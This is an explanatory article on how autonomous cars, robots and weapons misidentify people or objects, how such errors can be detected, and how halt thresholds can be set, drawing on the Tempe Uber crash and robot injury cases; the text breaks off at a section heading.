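# When autonomous machines should stop or hand over after misidentifying a person or object

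## How autonomous machines act on a wrong identification

Autonomous vehicles, industrial robots and some weapons act on what their software identifies in sensor data, such as a pedestrian, a cardboard box or an enemy radar. The software is sometimes wrong, and the machine then drives, grips or fires as if the person or object in front of it were something else. Whether anyone gets hurt depends largely on how soon the error is detected and how long the machine takes to stop.

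In July 2022 a chess-playing robot at the Moscow Open took a piece from its seven-year-old opponent, then grabbed and broke the boy's finger as he tried to move, the Associated Press reported in *Chess-playing robot breaks child’s finger at Moscow event* (2022). Accounts of the cause differ. Ryan Calo of the University of Washington, going by press reports, told the American radio station WYSU (2022) that he thought the robot was reaching for a chess piece and got the hand instead. Monash Lens' *A robot breaks a seven-year-old’s finger* (2022) gives this as one possible explanation. Colin McGourty wrote on the website chess24 that the robot had removed a piece from the square d1 and still had to put its own piece there when the boy recaptured on that square too early. If Calo is right, the software identified a finger as a chess piece. McGourty's account would fit software that had identified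 everything correctly but then acted on a position that had since changed. A better classifier might fix the first problem, but to avoid the second, the robot would need to check the square again before lowering its gripper.

A machine that acts on a wrong identification can kill someone. *Man crushed to death by industrial robot in South Korea* (1News, 2023) reports that a robot crushed a worker to death, and that police said it appeared to have identified him as a box of bell peppers.

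### From sensor to movement

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the classical self-driving car as running a chain of separate modules. Perception detects and classifies objects and estimates their positions and speeds. Prediction forecasts their paths over the next several seconds. Planning then picks a trajectory for the car, and a control layer turns it into commands for steering, throttle and brakes.

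The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, documented how an Uber test car's software processed a pedestrian before the car killed her in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The software never classified her as a pedestrian. The car carried one lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), eight radars and eleven cameras. When these detected an object, the software calculated its heading and speed, tracked it, and classified it as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It then used the category to help predict the object's path. For a vehicle in a travel lane, the software generally assumed a goal of continuing in that lane and predicted a path from that goal and the vehicle's earlier positions. It assigned no goal to an object classified as "other" and treated it as stationary.

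A wrong category caused harm by leading the software to predict the wrong path. Uber's design made this worse because the software discarded an object's tracking history every time it changed the object's category. Even when it corrected a label, it could lose the record of which way the object had been moving. Uber changed this design after the crash.

A picking robot can use a shorter chain, from detection through classification to a grip point, because it doesn't need to predict how a box will move. The chain can be shorter still in an autonomous weapon system, which selects and engages targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), such a weapon applies force when sensor readings fit a generalised "target profile",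 for instance the shape, radar signature or speed of a type of military vehicle. It need not contain any artificial intelligence, so a mine counts as an autonomous weapon.

These steps are less distinct in newer cars, because developers increasingly train the modules together. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, defines "end-to-end" systems by training that serves the final driving behaviour, and warns that the term does not imply a lack of internal structure. Some methods do leave out the intermediate steps. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) describes one that maps a camera image, other measurements and a high-level command directly to a driving action. A car that uses such a method may not classify people or objects at all. An engineer would then see only that the car is heading for someone, and could not apply a rule that requires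 a stop whenever the classification is doubtful.

### Four errors of identification

The software may detect nothing at all. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) attributes missed detections to models that generalise badly, degraded sensor input and components that fall out of sync. It distinguishes them from blind regions, which are whole areas hidden by the placement of the sensors. Missed detections are the clearest example of a silent failure, an error that the machine does not notice and so does not report. Machines can also fail to recognise places. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, recalled 3,871 cars because they could drive into closed freeway construction zones, with at least 13 incidents on record, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026).

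Misclassification means the software detects a person or object but assigns it the wrong category, as the police suspected in the bell-pepper case. A self-driving car may register a pedestrian as a cyclist or a vehicle. It can still avoid the person if it happens to predict their path correctly.

A machine can also identify the category correctly but mistake one individual for another. A robot may pick up the wrong customer's box, or a tracker may swap two pedestrians who pass in front of each other and assign each the other's direction. A similar error occurs when software loses track of an object and fails to recognize it when it reappears. In the experiments of *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), the perception system lost a lead vehicle on a highway for more than 0.4 s, and the controller treated it as newly detected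 when it reappeared. Braking began 0.6 s late on average, and 27.3% of the runs ended in a collision.

Finally, an identification can be correct when the software makes it but out of date when the machine acts on it. The chessboard in McGourty's account is an example that looks harmless. The ICRC raises the problem for attacks on people, whose status and protection can change rapidly before a strike. Overloaded processors lengthen this delay in any machine, so it acts on older information than its designers assumed.

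Software can also report an object where none exists. This error, called a phantom, is the reverse of a missed detection. It is likely to cause a false stop, meaning a halt when the identification was right or no danger existed. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) scores a phantom by the speed the car loses needlessly, and a missed object by the peak braking later required. On two public collections of driving data, 65% to 93% of the errors fell below the paper's chosen thresholds for a critical error. Other thresholds would give other percentages, and Kaul and colleagues do not offer the metrics as a substitute for tests in which the car reacts to its surroundings. But if these percentages are even roughly right, a car that halted at every perception error would usually halt unnecessarily.

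### Targets and obstacles

A target is a person or object that a machine directs its action at, such as a box to grip or a radar to strike. An obstacle is one that the action should avoid. According to the police, the South Korean worker became a target, since the arm closed on him because the robot had misidentified him. The pedestrian in Tempe was an obstacle, since the car would have driven up that road whether or not she was on it.

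When a machine acts on a target, the identification is its whole reason for acting. If that identification proves wrong, the machine should stop, even if it can't tell what the object really is. A robot that moves boxes, for example, only needs to detect that the object is not a box. Stopping before contact usually causes little disruption, because a box just stays on the belt a little longer. After contact, stopping may not be enough. A gripper that freezes keeps its hold, so it should open instead. *Chess robot grabs and breaks finger of seven-year-old opponent* (The Irish Times, 2022) describes a video in which the arm pinches the boy's finger for several seconds until four adults free him.

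An obstacle is harder to deal with. The machine is already moving for some other purpose, so doubt about the label does not settle what it should do. Ruling out a vehicle does not establish whether the object will move into the lane, and the right response might be to brake, steer round it or just slow down. Stopping also takes distance and can be dangerous if another car is close behind. Weapons can fail in both ways, by striking a person wrongly identified as a target or by harming a bystander the software never registered.

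### Halt, suspend, cancel, hand over

A halt is any interruption of an action under way, whether temporary or final. A suspended action may resume once a stated condition holds. For example, a robot arm may stop while someone stands beside it and restart when the person has left. To cancel an action is to end it for good, so that resuming takes a new decision. The law of armed conflict uses both terms, "suspend" and "cancel", for the duty to stop an attack whose target proves unlawful.

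A handover transfers control, or one decision, from the machine to a person without stopping the machine. A car, for example, keeps moving while the person looks up and works out what is happening.

A car's level of automation determines whether it has such a person to take over. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sets out the levels from 0 to 5. Up to Level 2, a human drives or supervises throughout. From Level 3 upwards, an automated driving system performs the complete driving task while it is engaged, including crash avoidance. Level 3 still requires a person on board who is receptive to a request to intervene and responds in time, according to the role table in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*. If something fails at Level 4, the system itself brings the car to a minimal risk condition, which is a stable,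 stopped state, according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*. A Level 5 system does the same, without limits on where the car can operate.

At Level 3, according to the vehicle safety blog Safe Autonomy (2021), the person takes over when equipment or software fails but has no duty to notice objects that a fault-free system misses. Safe Autonomy calls it a common misconception that this person is a safeguard against misclassification. Misclassifications often trigger no fault report, so the system may never ask the person to take over. In a test car, such as the one in Tempe, the operator's job is instead to watch the road the whole time.

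### The halt timeline

The error occurs when the software makes a wrong identification or keeps using one that has become wrong. The first evidence arrives when sensor data contradict the identification, for example when a supposedly parked vehicle starts to cross the road at walking pace. Recognition comes when the software or a person registers that the identification is or may be wrong. A command to halt follows, and the physical stop comes when the machine has stopped moving. The deadline for this sequence, called the last moment to stop, is the latest time at which a halt can still prevent the harm.

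Take a car travelling at 20 m/s, which is 72 km/h or about 45 mph. Suppose that 1.9 s pass between the first evidence and the start of braking, and that the car then slows at 7 m/s², the limit that Uber had set for automated braking in its test cars. During the delay the car covers

20 m/s × 1.9 s = 38 m.

Under constant braking the speed *v* falls evenly to zero. The car therefore averages *v*/2 over a braking time of *v*/*a*, where *a* is the deceleration, and the braking distance is the product of the two:

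*v*²/2*a* = 20² / (2 × 7) = 28.6 m.

Together that makes 66.6 m, more than half of it before the car has begun to slow.

If a person is standing still in the lane, 60 m ahead of the car at the first evidence, the car must start braking within 1.57 s, while it is still 28.6 m away, to stop in time. It starts at 1.9 s, a third of a second late and with 22 m left, and hits the person at about 9.6 m/s, or 35 km/h. Braking late is still well worth doing, because the impact would otherwise be at 72 km/h. If the person is walking across, the car may be able to brake later and still avoid them, because slowing down gives them more time to clear the lane.

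Different rules work on different parts of this sequence. The table divides the 1.9 s in an arbitrary way, for illustration only.

| Interval | Time | Distance at 20 m/s | Rules that try to shorten it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error to first evidence | varies | varies | Requirements for sensors; repeated checks of an earlier identification |
| First evidence to recognition | 1.2 s | 24 m | Duties to monitor the software for its own errors |
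| Recognition to command | 0.5 s | 10 m | Halt thresholds (how probable an error must be before the machine has to stop); time limits for a handover; the duty to cancel or suspend an attack |
| Command to start of braking | 0.2 s | 4 m | Technical standards for brakes and actuators |
| Start of braking to physical stop | 2.9 s | 28.6 m | Braking standards; speed limits |

Police in Tempe worked out that the Uber car could have decelerated at an average of 0.92 g on that road, roughly 9 m/s². Braking that hard would shorten the braking distance in the example by only 6.4 m, the same saving as recognising the error 0.32 s sooner. In the experiments on highway following, braking after a lost track came 0.6 s late on average, which would add 12 m at the example's speed. A slower car covers less ground during the delay and needs less distance to brake, so at 10 m/s the same car stops in 26.1 m.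 A rule that keeps people at a minimum distance from a robot doesn't shorten any of the intervals, but it gives the robot more time before it must begin to stop.

Engineers sometimes count this deadline in camera frames. In a worked example in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a car approaches a stopped vehicle, and its tracker loses the vehicle after nine consecutive missed detections. Five more misses lead to a crash. The tracker tolerates gaps so that the car does not react to every flicker in the detections, but by the time it loses the vehicle, most of the available frames have passed.

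The deadline can also pass before the machine has any evidence to act on. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who had come out from behind a tall SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo said in a statement, printed in Fox News's *Driverless Waymo vehicle strikes child in California* (2026), that the car detected the child immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Police reported no injuries, and Motor1 still described the collision as under investigation in June. If Waymo's account is accurate, the software identified the child correctly and immediately, so neither closer monitoring nor a lower threshold for halting would have prevented the contact, though driving past the SUV more slowly might have.

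## How a machine can find out that its identification is wrong

Classifiers usually report a confidence score with each label, and a low score is often the first evidence that the label may be wrong. A car's software might rate an object as 90% likely to be a pedestrian, 7% a cyclist and 3% a vehicle. Evidence can also come from a second sensor, how the object behaves over the next few frames, a separate program that monitors the classifier, or a person nearby.

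### Confidence and calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of 100 identifications that it makes with 90% confidence, about 90 should be right. If only 70 are, the classifier is overconfident, and a designer who planned for 10 errors in every 100 will get 30. In symbols, calibration requires that

P(label correct | confidence = *p*) = *p*

for every value of *p*. Engineers check this on test data by sorting the identifications into bands of similar confidence and counting the correct ones in each band.

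A calibration check only covers conditions like those in the test, so a classifier that is calibrated on dry city streets may be badly overconfident in snow. Calibration also describes labels as a group, so it doesn't show which 10 of 100 labels given with 90% confidence are wrong. If 90% of the objects on a conveyor belt are boxes, a program that reports "box, 90%" every time is perfectly calibrated, but it would report the same for a worker's arm.

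### Declining to answer

Some classifiers can abstain, giving no label when they are too unsure. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) distinguishes novelty rejection, where the input lies outside the training data, from ambiguity rejection, where it lies close to the boundary between categories. Someone on a kick scooter, for example, might lie close to the boundary between pedestrian and cyclist. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) credits Chow with establishing in 1970 that, for a given penalty for abstaining, the best rule is to abstain when confidence falls below a threshold.

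Engineers judge a classifier that can abstain by its risk–coverage curve. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) defines coverage as the share of cases answered and risk as the error rate among them. Suppose software labels 1,000 objects and gets 50 wrong, an error rate of 5% at full coverage. If it abstains below 80% confidence, it might answer 800 cases and get 16 wrong, or 2%. If it abstains below 95%, it might answer 500 and get 3 wrong, or 0.6%. The curve joins these points. In 2017 Geifman and El-Yaniv reached an error rate of 2% on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, while answering 60% of cases. They counted an answer as right if the correct category was among the classifier's top five.

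*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) explains that the curve depends on the order of the scores, because that order determines which cases the classifier still answers as coverage falls. A classifier whose scores are all ten points too high is poorly calibrated, but its curve is the same as it would be with the correct scores. An error with a very high score damages the curve much more, because it stays among the answered cases until almost no others are left.

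A picking robot that is unsure what a box is can abstain and let it go past with little consequence, but a car that abstains still has to respond to the object in its lane without knowing what it is.

### Contradictions between sensors and over time

If the camera's software reports a pedestrian where the lidar's software reports nothing, at least one of them is wrong, however confident both are. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera-only and a lidar-only detector on the same scenes from nuScenes, a public collection of driving data, and compared the results with 187,544 annotated objects. The lidar alone found 22.4% of the objects and the camera alone found 8.6%, so the two disagreed about 31.0%. A car that stopped at every such disagreement could hardly drive. The camera did relatively well on small objects. It alone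 found 16.8% of the traffic cones but only 2.9% of the trucks. Cao and colleagues counted missed objects, so their figures do not show how often two sensors would label the same object differently.

A contradiction between sensors also doesn't show which one is wrong. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) suggests an optional step in which software predicts the current scene from earlier frames and the car's own motion, then compares each sensor's data with the prediction. If the camera data differs from the prediction and the radar data doesn't, the camera is probably at fault. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a monitor that compares the results of several different perception models inside a zone around the vehicle and excludes inconsistent results before combining the rest. But if only one model has detected a pedestrian, a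 rule that excludes the result that disagrees with the others would discard that detection.

A machine can detect some misidentifications with a single sensor by checking whether an object's label changes over time. Tracking software follows an object from frame to frame, and a vehicle can't turn into a bicycle, so a label that keeps changing on one tracked object must be wrong at least part of the time. In Tempe, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the pedestrian's label alternated several times between "vehicle" and "other" in little more than a second. This check doesn't require a confidence score, but it works only if the tracker hasn't confused two objects.

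Motion and size can contradict a label too. Software can store a plausible range of each for every category and compare it with what the sensors measure. A box on a conveyor belt moves with the belt, so a "box" that moves sideways is probably something else. An object half a metre wide that crosses the road at walking pace is unlikely to be a car. Because these measurements don't come from the classifier, they can help reveal its errors. They can also miss errors, since a person who bends over the belt and keeps still could pass for a box.

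### Inputs unlike the training data

An input is "out of distribution" if it is unlike the software's training data. One simple score is the input's distance from the nearest training examples. Other methods train a network to pick out foreign objects. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses training scenes of streets with objects from other photographs pasted in at random sizes and places, and tests on five collections that include animals, unusual vehicles, boxes and debris. One of its measures is the false-positive rate at 95% detection, which is the share of ordinary pixels wrongly marked as foreign when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the foreign ones.

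For software that detects whole objects, similar measures can make a method look better than it is. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) argues that the current benchmark tests how well a method recognises the detector's incorrect predictions. If the detector misses an unknown object entirely, there is no prediction to judge, so the method's score does not drop, even though this is the most dangerous case for a car.

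An unfamiliar object need not be dangerous. *Detecting What Matters* (2025) examines what a car needs to know about objects outside its categories, and gives the example of a heavy metal object in the lane that software could mistake for trash. An engine block and a crumpled carrier bag may be equally unfamiliar, so an unfamiliarity score alone does not show which of them the car can drive over. The software can also misclassify an object that looks ordinary.

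### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor is a separate program that checks the main software while the machine is working. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) built one for a lidar detector, a neural network that computes its result in layers. The monitor takes simple statistics, such as the mean and maximum, of the values in the early and middle layers over four frames. It uses them to estimate whether the detector has missed a road user in a corridor up to 50 m ahead.

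*EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) describes a monitor that predicts collisions from the messages passed between the modules of Apollo, Baidu's driving software, so it can warn of a crash without locating the mistake behind it. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tests monitors for driving models that write out their reasoning. These monitors check whether the planned path matches that reasoning.

| Monitor | Test data | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Delay |
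|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yatbaz and colleagues: missed road users | nuScenes, 6,019 frames | 80% of frames with a miss (95% at a lower threshold) | 50% of the other frames (76%) | 0.159 ms for the final stage |
| Cheng and colleagues: collision within 3 s | Simulator, 75 highway and 132 intersection runs | 49% of the dangerous frames on the highway, 65% at the intersection | Threshold set for 5% of safe frames | 2.49 ms |
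| *Drive the Thoughts*: unsafe paths, weaker set-ups | 100 planned paths | 5–6 of 9 | 28–44 of 91 | Too slow to check every plan |

In the experiments of Yatbaz and colleagues, the detector's confidence scores were worse than chance at revealing missed objects, probably because crowded scenes produce both more misses and higher top scores. The monitor did better, scoring 0.704 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But only 918 of the 6,019 test frames contained a miss, so if the monitor caught 80% of these, it would raise about 730 correct alarms and about 2,560 false ones. Yatbaz and colleagues present the monitor as a supplement to other evidence and do not claim that it could ensure safety alone.

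Apollo's signals arrived 20 times a second, so even a 5% false-alarm rate averages one false alarm every second. On the simulated highway, the monitor raised an alarm in all 25 runs that ended in a collision, a median of 4.2 s ahead. Cheng and colleagues report a precision of 37.3% for these alarms, so 67 runs had one, including 42 of the 50 that ended without a collision. At the intersection, the monitor raised an alarm before 98 of 99 collisions, a median of 2.8 s ahead, and by the same calculation in 26 of the 33 runs without a collision. Such an alarm might justify easing off the accelerator, but it is too unreliable to trigger an emergency stop.

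*Drive the Thoughts* includes only nine unsafe paths, too few for a dependable detection rate. Its better set-ups, which took account of lanes, caught more of these paths but still raised 18 to 38 false alarms. The driving model produced ten plans a second, and monitors that wrote out their reasoning could not keep up. But consecutive plans overlap by several seconds, so a monitor may not have to check every one. The other two monitors need only milliseconds, but their weakness is the quality of the evidence.

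### Contact sensors and bystanders

A robot arm can measure the force at its joints or gripper and compare it with the force that its task should require. If the gripper closes on something softer or narrower than a box, or meets resistance in what should be empty space, the identification or the robot's model of the scene is wrong. This check works even when the camera's software assigns complete confidence to its identification, but it detects the error only after the arm has touched the person. If the arm needs 0.1 s to react, it travels another 2.5 cm at 0.25 m/s, or 20 cm at 2 m/s, before it begins to slow. Force sensing can therefore prevent injury only where the machine is slow and weak enough for the first contact to be harmless, which rules out a car at speed.

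A bystander can report an error by pressing an emergency stop, calling the operator or shouting to whoever is at the controls. People don't share the software's blind spots, so their reports are valuable evidence. But the bystander has to notice the error, understand it and find a way to reach the machine or its operator, which usually takes longer than the second or two that a car has to react. Reports are more useful for errors that last or recur, such as a robotaxi stuck in front of a fire hose or a robot that keeps reaching for the wrong shelf.

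### Confident errors

Suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier makes 10,000 identifications, each with 99% confidence. About 100 of them will be wrong, but no confidence threshold can separate these from the correct ones because they all have the same score. A missed object is even harder to detect because it has no label and therefore no confidence score.

A rule that requires the machine to stop "when it detects an error" does not stop it after a confident error. The computation that produced the wrong label also produced the high confidence score, so the machine detects no error and could hit someone while complying with the rule. According to the NTSB, Uber's system did not report any sensor or system failure on the trip that ended in the Tempe crash.

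Yatbaz and colleagues' result qualifies this a little. The values inside their detector held some information about missed objects, even though its confidence scores did not help. Internal values can therefore help reveal a confident error, but so far only weakly. A monitor that catches most of the errors also flags about half or more of the error-free frames.

A more workable rule would name evidence that can exist even when the classifier reports high confidence, such as conflicting readings from two sensors or movement that would be impossible if the object's label were correct. It could also require precautions whether or not an error has been detected.

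### Sensors that share a weakness

The usual way to guard against confident errors is to add sensors of different kinds. If two sensors each miss 10% of objects and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 1% of objects. If they fail in the same situations, both can miss as many as 10%.

Data from Cao and colleagues can be used to test this. Distant objects are hard for any sensor to detect, so the table compares miss rates for objects at similar distances. The last column is the product of the two detectors' miss rates, which is the share of objects both would miss if their errors were unrelated.

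| Distance | Camera missed | Lidar missed | Both missed | Both, if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% |

At every distance, the two detectors missed the same object more often than they would have if their errors were unrelated. Within 10 m, multiplying their miss rates would underestimate joint failures by almost half. Even so, adding the second sensor cut misses within 10 m from 15.6% for the lidar alone to 5.2%. The absolute figures depend on these two detectors and would fall with better ones.

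Different sensors can fail for the same reason. Strong light can overexpose a camera and saturate a lidar at the same moment, and *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) found that this significantly increased safety violations. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), radar and lidar work on different principles but may miss the same stationary object, because the algorithms behind both sometimes have difficulty distinguishing such objects from the background. The paper concludes that using different sensor principles can reduce common causes of failure but not eliminate them.

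Other causes lie in how the software combines data from the sensors. According to Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, a small shift in a sensor's mounting puts the objects it detects in the wrong place while each sensor still appears healthy. Software faults can also freeze or delay the data before the car combines them. The toolkit that Possenti and colleagues released to imitate such faults delays camera images by up to 0.8 s, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 16 m. They don't measure how often these faults happen on real roads. They suggest comparing sensors with one another to detect misalignment, and checking timestamps and frame order to detect stale data. A timestamp check has the advantage that it doesn't depend on what is in the picture.

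Extra sensors don't help if the error comes after perception. Uber's self-driving system made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and adding a fourth kind of sensor would not have changed that.

### Caution and limits on where the machine works

A second approach is to be careful with anything the machine has not positively identified. By contrast, Uber's software in Tempe did not treat an object labelled "other" as a possible obstacle unless it was directly in the car's path. A more cautious design would assume that an unidentified object might be a person and might move. Similarly, a cautious robot would close its gripper only if several checks confirmed that the target was a box. The machine then doesn't need to discover an error before it holds back, but it will sometimes stop unnecessarily for carrier bags and steam.

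Caution toward unidentified objects fails when the machine is confidently wrong, because a pedestrian labelled "box, 99%" counts as identified. A stricter rule is to avoid anything solid in the machine's path, whatever its label, much as some factory sensors stop a robot when they detect any presence. This prevents a wrong label from causing a collision with a stationary obstacle. However, it doesn't help with objects the sensors miss, and a car still needs some idea of what a moving object is to predict where it will go.

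Operators can also restrict where the machine works. A robot behind a fence seldom meets a person, and a car on a few familiar streets encounters fewer things unlike its training data, so the calibration measured in testing is more likely to hold. After the crash, Uber resumed its tests on a one-mile loop with a speed limit of 25 mph, which gave the car more time to correct a mistake. Restrictions work best when something other than the classifier enforces them, such as a fence or a map that the system needs before it will engage, as Uber's did. If the car has to recognise the boundary itself, it can misidentify that too, as with the Waymo cars that could drive into closed construction zones.

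## How sure a machine must be before it stops

Evidence that a machine has misidentified something is seldom conclusive, so its designers have to set a halt threshold, which is how strong the evidence must be before the machine stops. A car with a high threshold will sometimes hit a person its sensors had partly detected, while a car with a low one will brake for carrier bags, shadows and steam. The right threshold depends mainly on how bad each of these mistakes is.

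### The expected-cost rule

Let *p* be the probability that the machine is making a dangerous error, for instance driving at a person whom its software has labelled "box". Let *M* be the loss from carrying on if the danger is real, and *F* the loss from a false stop. Suppose for now that stopping prevents the whole of *M*. Carrying on then costs *pM* on average. Stopping costs (1 − *p*)*F* on average, because the stop is a waste only if there was no danger. Stopping is the cheaper choice when

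*pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*,

which rearranges to

*p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*).

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two losses. If carrying on into a real danger is 1,000 times as bad as a false stop, then *M* = 1000, *F* = 1, and the threshold is 1/1001, or about 0.1%. The machine should therefore stop even if it is 99.8% likely that nothing is wrong. A false stop is worse if the machine brakes hard on a busy road, because the car behind may hit it. With *F* = 20, the threshold rises to 20/1020, or about 2%.

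These losses are illustrative, but the threshold will be far below 50% whenever hitting someone is much worse than stopping unnecessarily. A 50% threshold would be right only if the two were equally bad.

For a robot that picks up boxes, a false stop may interrupt production for only a few seconds. With *F* = 0.01 the threshold is 0.001%, and few classifiers could reliably estimate a probability that small. That is a reason to use a cruder rule, such as stopping the robot whenever anything enters its working area.

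Some wrong labels are harmless, so the probability *p* is not simply 100% minus the classifier's confidence. The estimate also has to be calibrated, because software that estimates the risk at 0.05% when it is really 0.5% will continue when it should stop.

### Rare dangers and false alarms

Most things a car passes are harmless, so an alarm is weaker evidence of danger than it appears. Suppose that 1 case in 10,000 is dangerous, and that a detector raises an alarm in 99% of the dangerous cases (its sensitivity) and in 1% of the harmless ones (its false-alarm rate). A million cases would then divide as follows:

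| | Dangerous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 99 | 9,999 |
| No alarm | 1 | 989,901 |

Of the 10,098 alarms, 99 are real. An alarm therefore raises the probability of danger about a hundredfold, from 0.01% to about 1%, but about 99% of alarms are still false.

A 1% chance that an alarm is correct is above the 0.1% threshold for the gentler stop but below the 2% threshold for hard braking. If the car makes the gentler stop at every alarm, its false stops cause 9,999 units of harm and its correct stops prevent 99,000. If it brakes hard at every alarm, the false stops cause nearly 200,000 units of harm to prevent the same 99,000. To justify hard braking on a single alarm, engineers would have to get the false-alarm rate below about 0.5% without losing sensitivity.

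Real monitors can be much weaker than this detector. Yatbaz and colleagues built one that flagged 80% of the frames with a missed road user and 50% of the others. If such misses occurred in 1 frame in 10,000, an alarm would raise the probability of a miss from 0.01% to only 0.016%. In their test, where misses were far more common, more than a fifth of the alarms were correct. A test set with many hard cases can therefore make an alarm look more reliable than it would be on an ordinary drive.

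The base rate also varies by place. Outside a school at the end of the day, 1 case in 1,000 might be dangerous. At that rate, about 9% of the same detector's alarms are real, and hard braking is justified. A car could reasonably ease off the accelerator after an alarm on an empty road and brake hard after an identical alarm outside the school.

### Slowing first and braking later

A gentle response needs less evidence because it does less harm when it is unnecessary. With the losses above, a car could ease off when *p* passes 0.1% and brake hard when it passes 2%.

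Slowing early also gives a machine more time to decide whether to stop. In the earlier example, a car is travelling at 20 m/s and a person is standing in its lane 60 m ahead. If the car holds its speed, it must start braking at 7 m/s² within 1.57 s. If it first slows at a gentle 2 m/s², then after *t* seconds it has covered 20*t* − *t*² metres, its speed is 20 − 2*t*, and it needs another (20 − 2*t*)²/14 metres to stop at 7 m/s². Setting the sum of the two distances to 60 m gives *t* = 2.52 s. The car has almost a second longer to collect evidence, and if the alarm is false, it has only slowed from 20 to 15 m/s.

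Even gentle slowing has drawbacks. A car that meets 1,000 harmless objects an hour, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, would slow unnecessarily ten times an hour. Passengers might tolerate this, but a driver following closely might not.

US law is due to require two stages in ordinary cars as well, from September 2029 at the earliest. Under the federal regulation, the eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, a car approaching a pedestrian must warn its driver and also brake by itself. A false warning is less disruptive than false braking because it doesn't change the car's speed. In the tests that combine automatic and manual braking, the tester presses the brake pedal 1 s after the warning. A driverless car has no one to warn, so it has to slow down instead.

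### What confirmation costs

The expected-cost rule compares stopping now with not stopping at all, but a machine can also wait and look again. Suppose that the first alarm puts the danger at 1%, and that a second, unrelated check has the same 99% sensitivity and 1% false-alarm rate. If the check agrees, the probability rises to about 50%, and if it disagrees, the probability drops back to 0.01%. Waiting for it would prevent 99% of the false hard stops. (Two checks that share a weakness would achieve less, and a second look through the same camera half a second later is not an unrelated check.)

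Until the last moment to stop, this waiting costs almost nothing. After that the price rises abruptly. If a car starts braking τ seconds too late, it is *v*τ metres too close when it begins, and it hits a stationary obstacle at

√(2*av*τ),

where *v* is its original speed and *a* its deceleration. At 20 m/s and 7 m/s² this gives:

| Delay past the last moment to stop | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
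| 0 s | 0 |
| 0.1 s | 5.3 m/s (19 km/h) |
| 0.2 s | 7.5 m/s (27 km/h) |
| 0.5 s | 11.8 m/s (43 km/h) |
| 1.0 s | 16.7 m/s (60 km/h) |

Half a second of checking is a sensible precaution when the obstacle is 60 m away, but at 28 m it turns a near miss into an impact at 43 km/h. A fixed confirmation period is the same at both distances. It would be better to let the car keep checking until the last moment when it can still stop in time, and then act on its probability estimate at that point.

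Braking after that moment still prevents part of the harm. If it prevents a share *r*, the threshold becomes *F*/(*F* + *rM*). The threshold rises as *r* shrinks, because stopping prevents less harm, but it seldom rises far, as the crash in Tempe shows.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber had converted for automated driving killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue, away from any crosswalk. The road was dry and had street lighting. The car was traveling in the right-hand lane at about 45 mph, with one operator in the driver's seat. The account below follows the NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

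The car's radar detected her 5.6 s before impact, when she was roughly 350 feet (107 m) away. The software tracked her from then on, with these results:

| Time before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 s | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8–2.7 s | Vehicle and "other" in turn | Standing still or along the left lane |
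| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 s | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The woman was walking steadily across the road, but the software erased the record of her movement each time it changed her label. It then predicted that she would stand still or, once a "vehicle" or "bicycle" label had lasted a little while, that she would follow the lane, parallel to the car. For more than four seconds, none of the predicted paths crossed the car's, so the repeated label changes did not trigger braking.

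At 1.5 s the software planned to steer round her on the right. She was walking towards that side, so the plan could work only if she stood still. Three tenths of a second later the plan no longer worked, and the software registered an emergency.

#### The suppressed second

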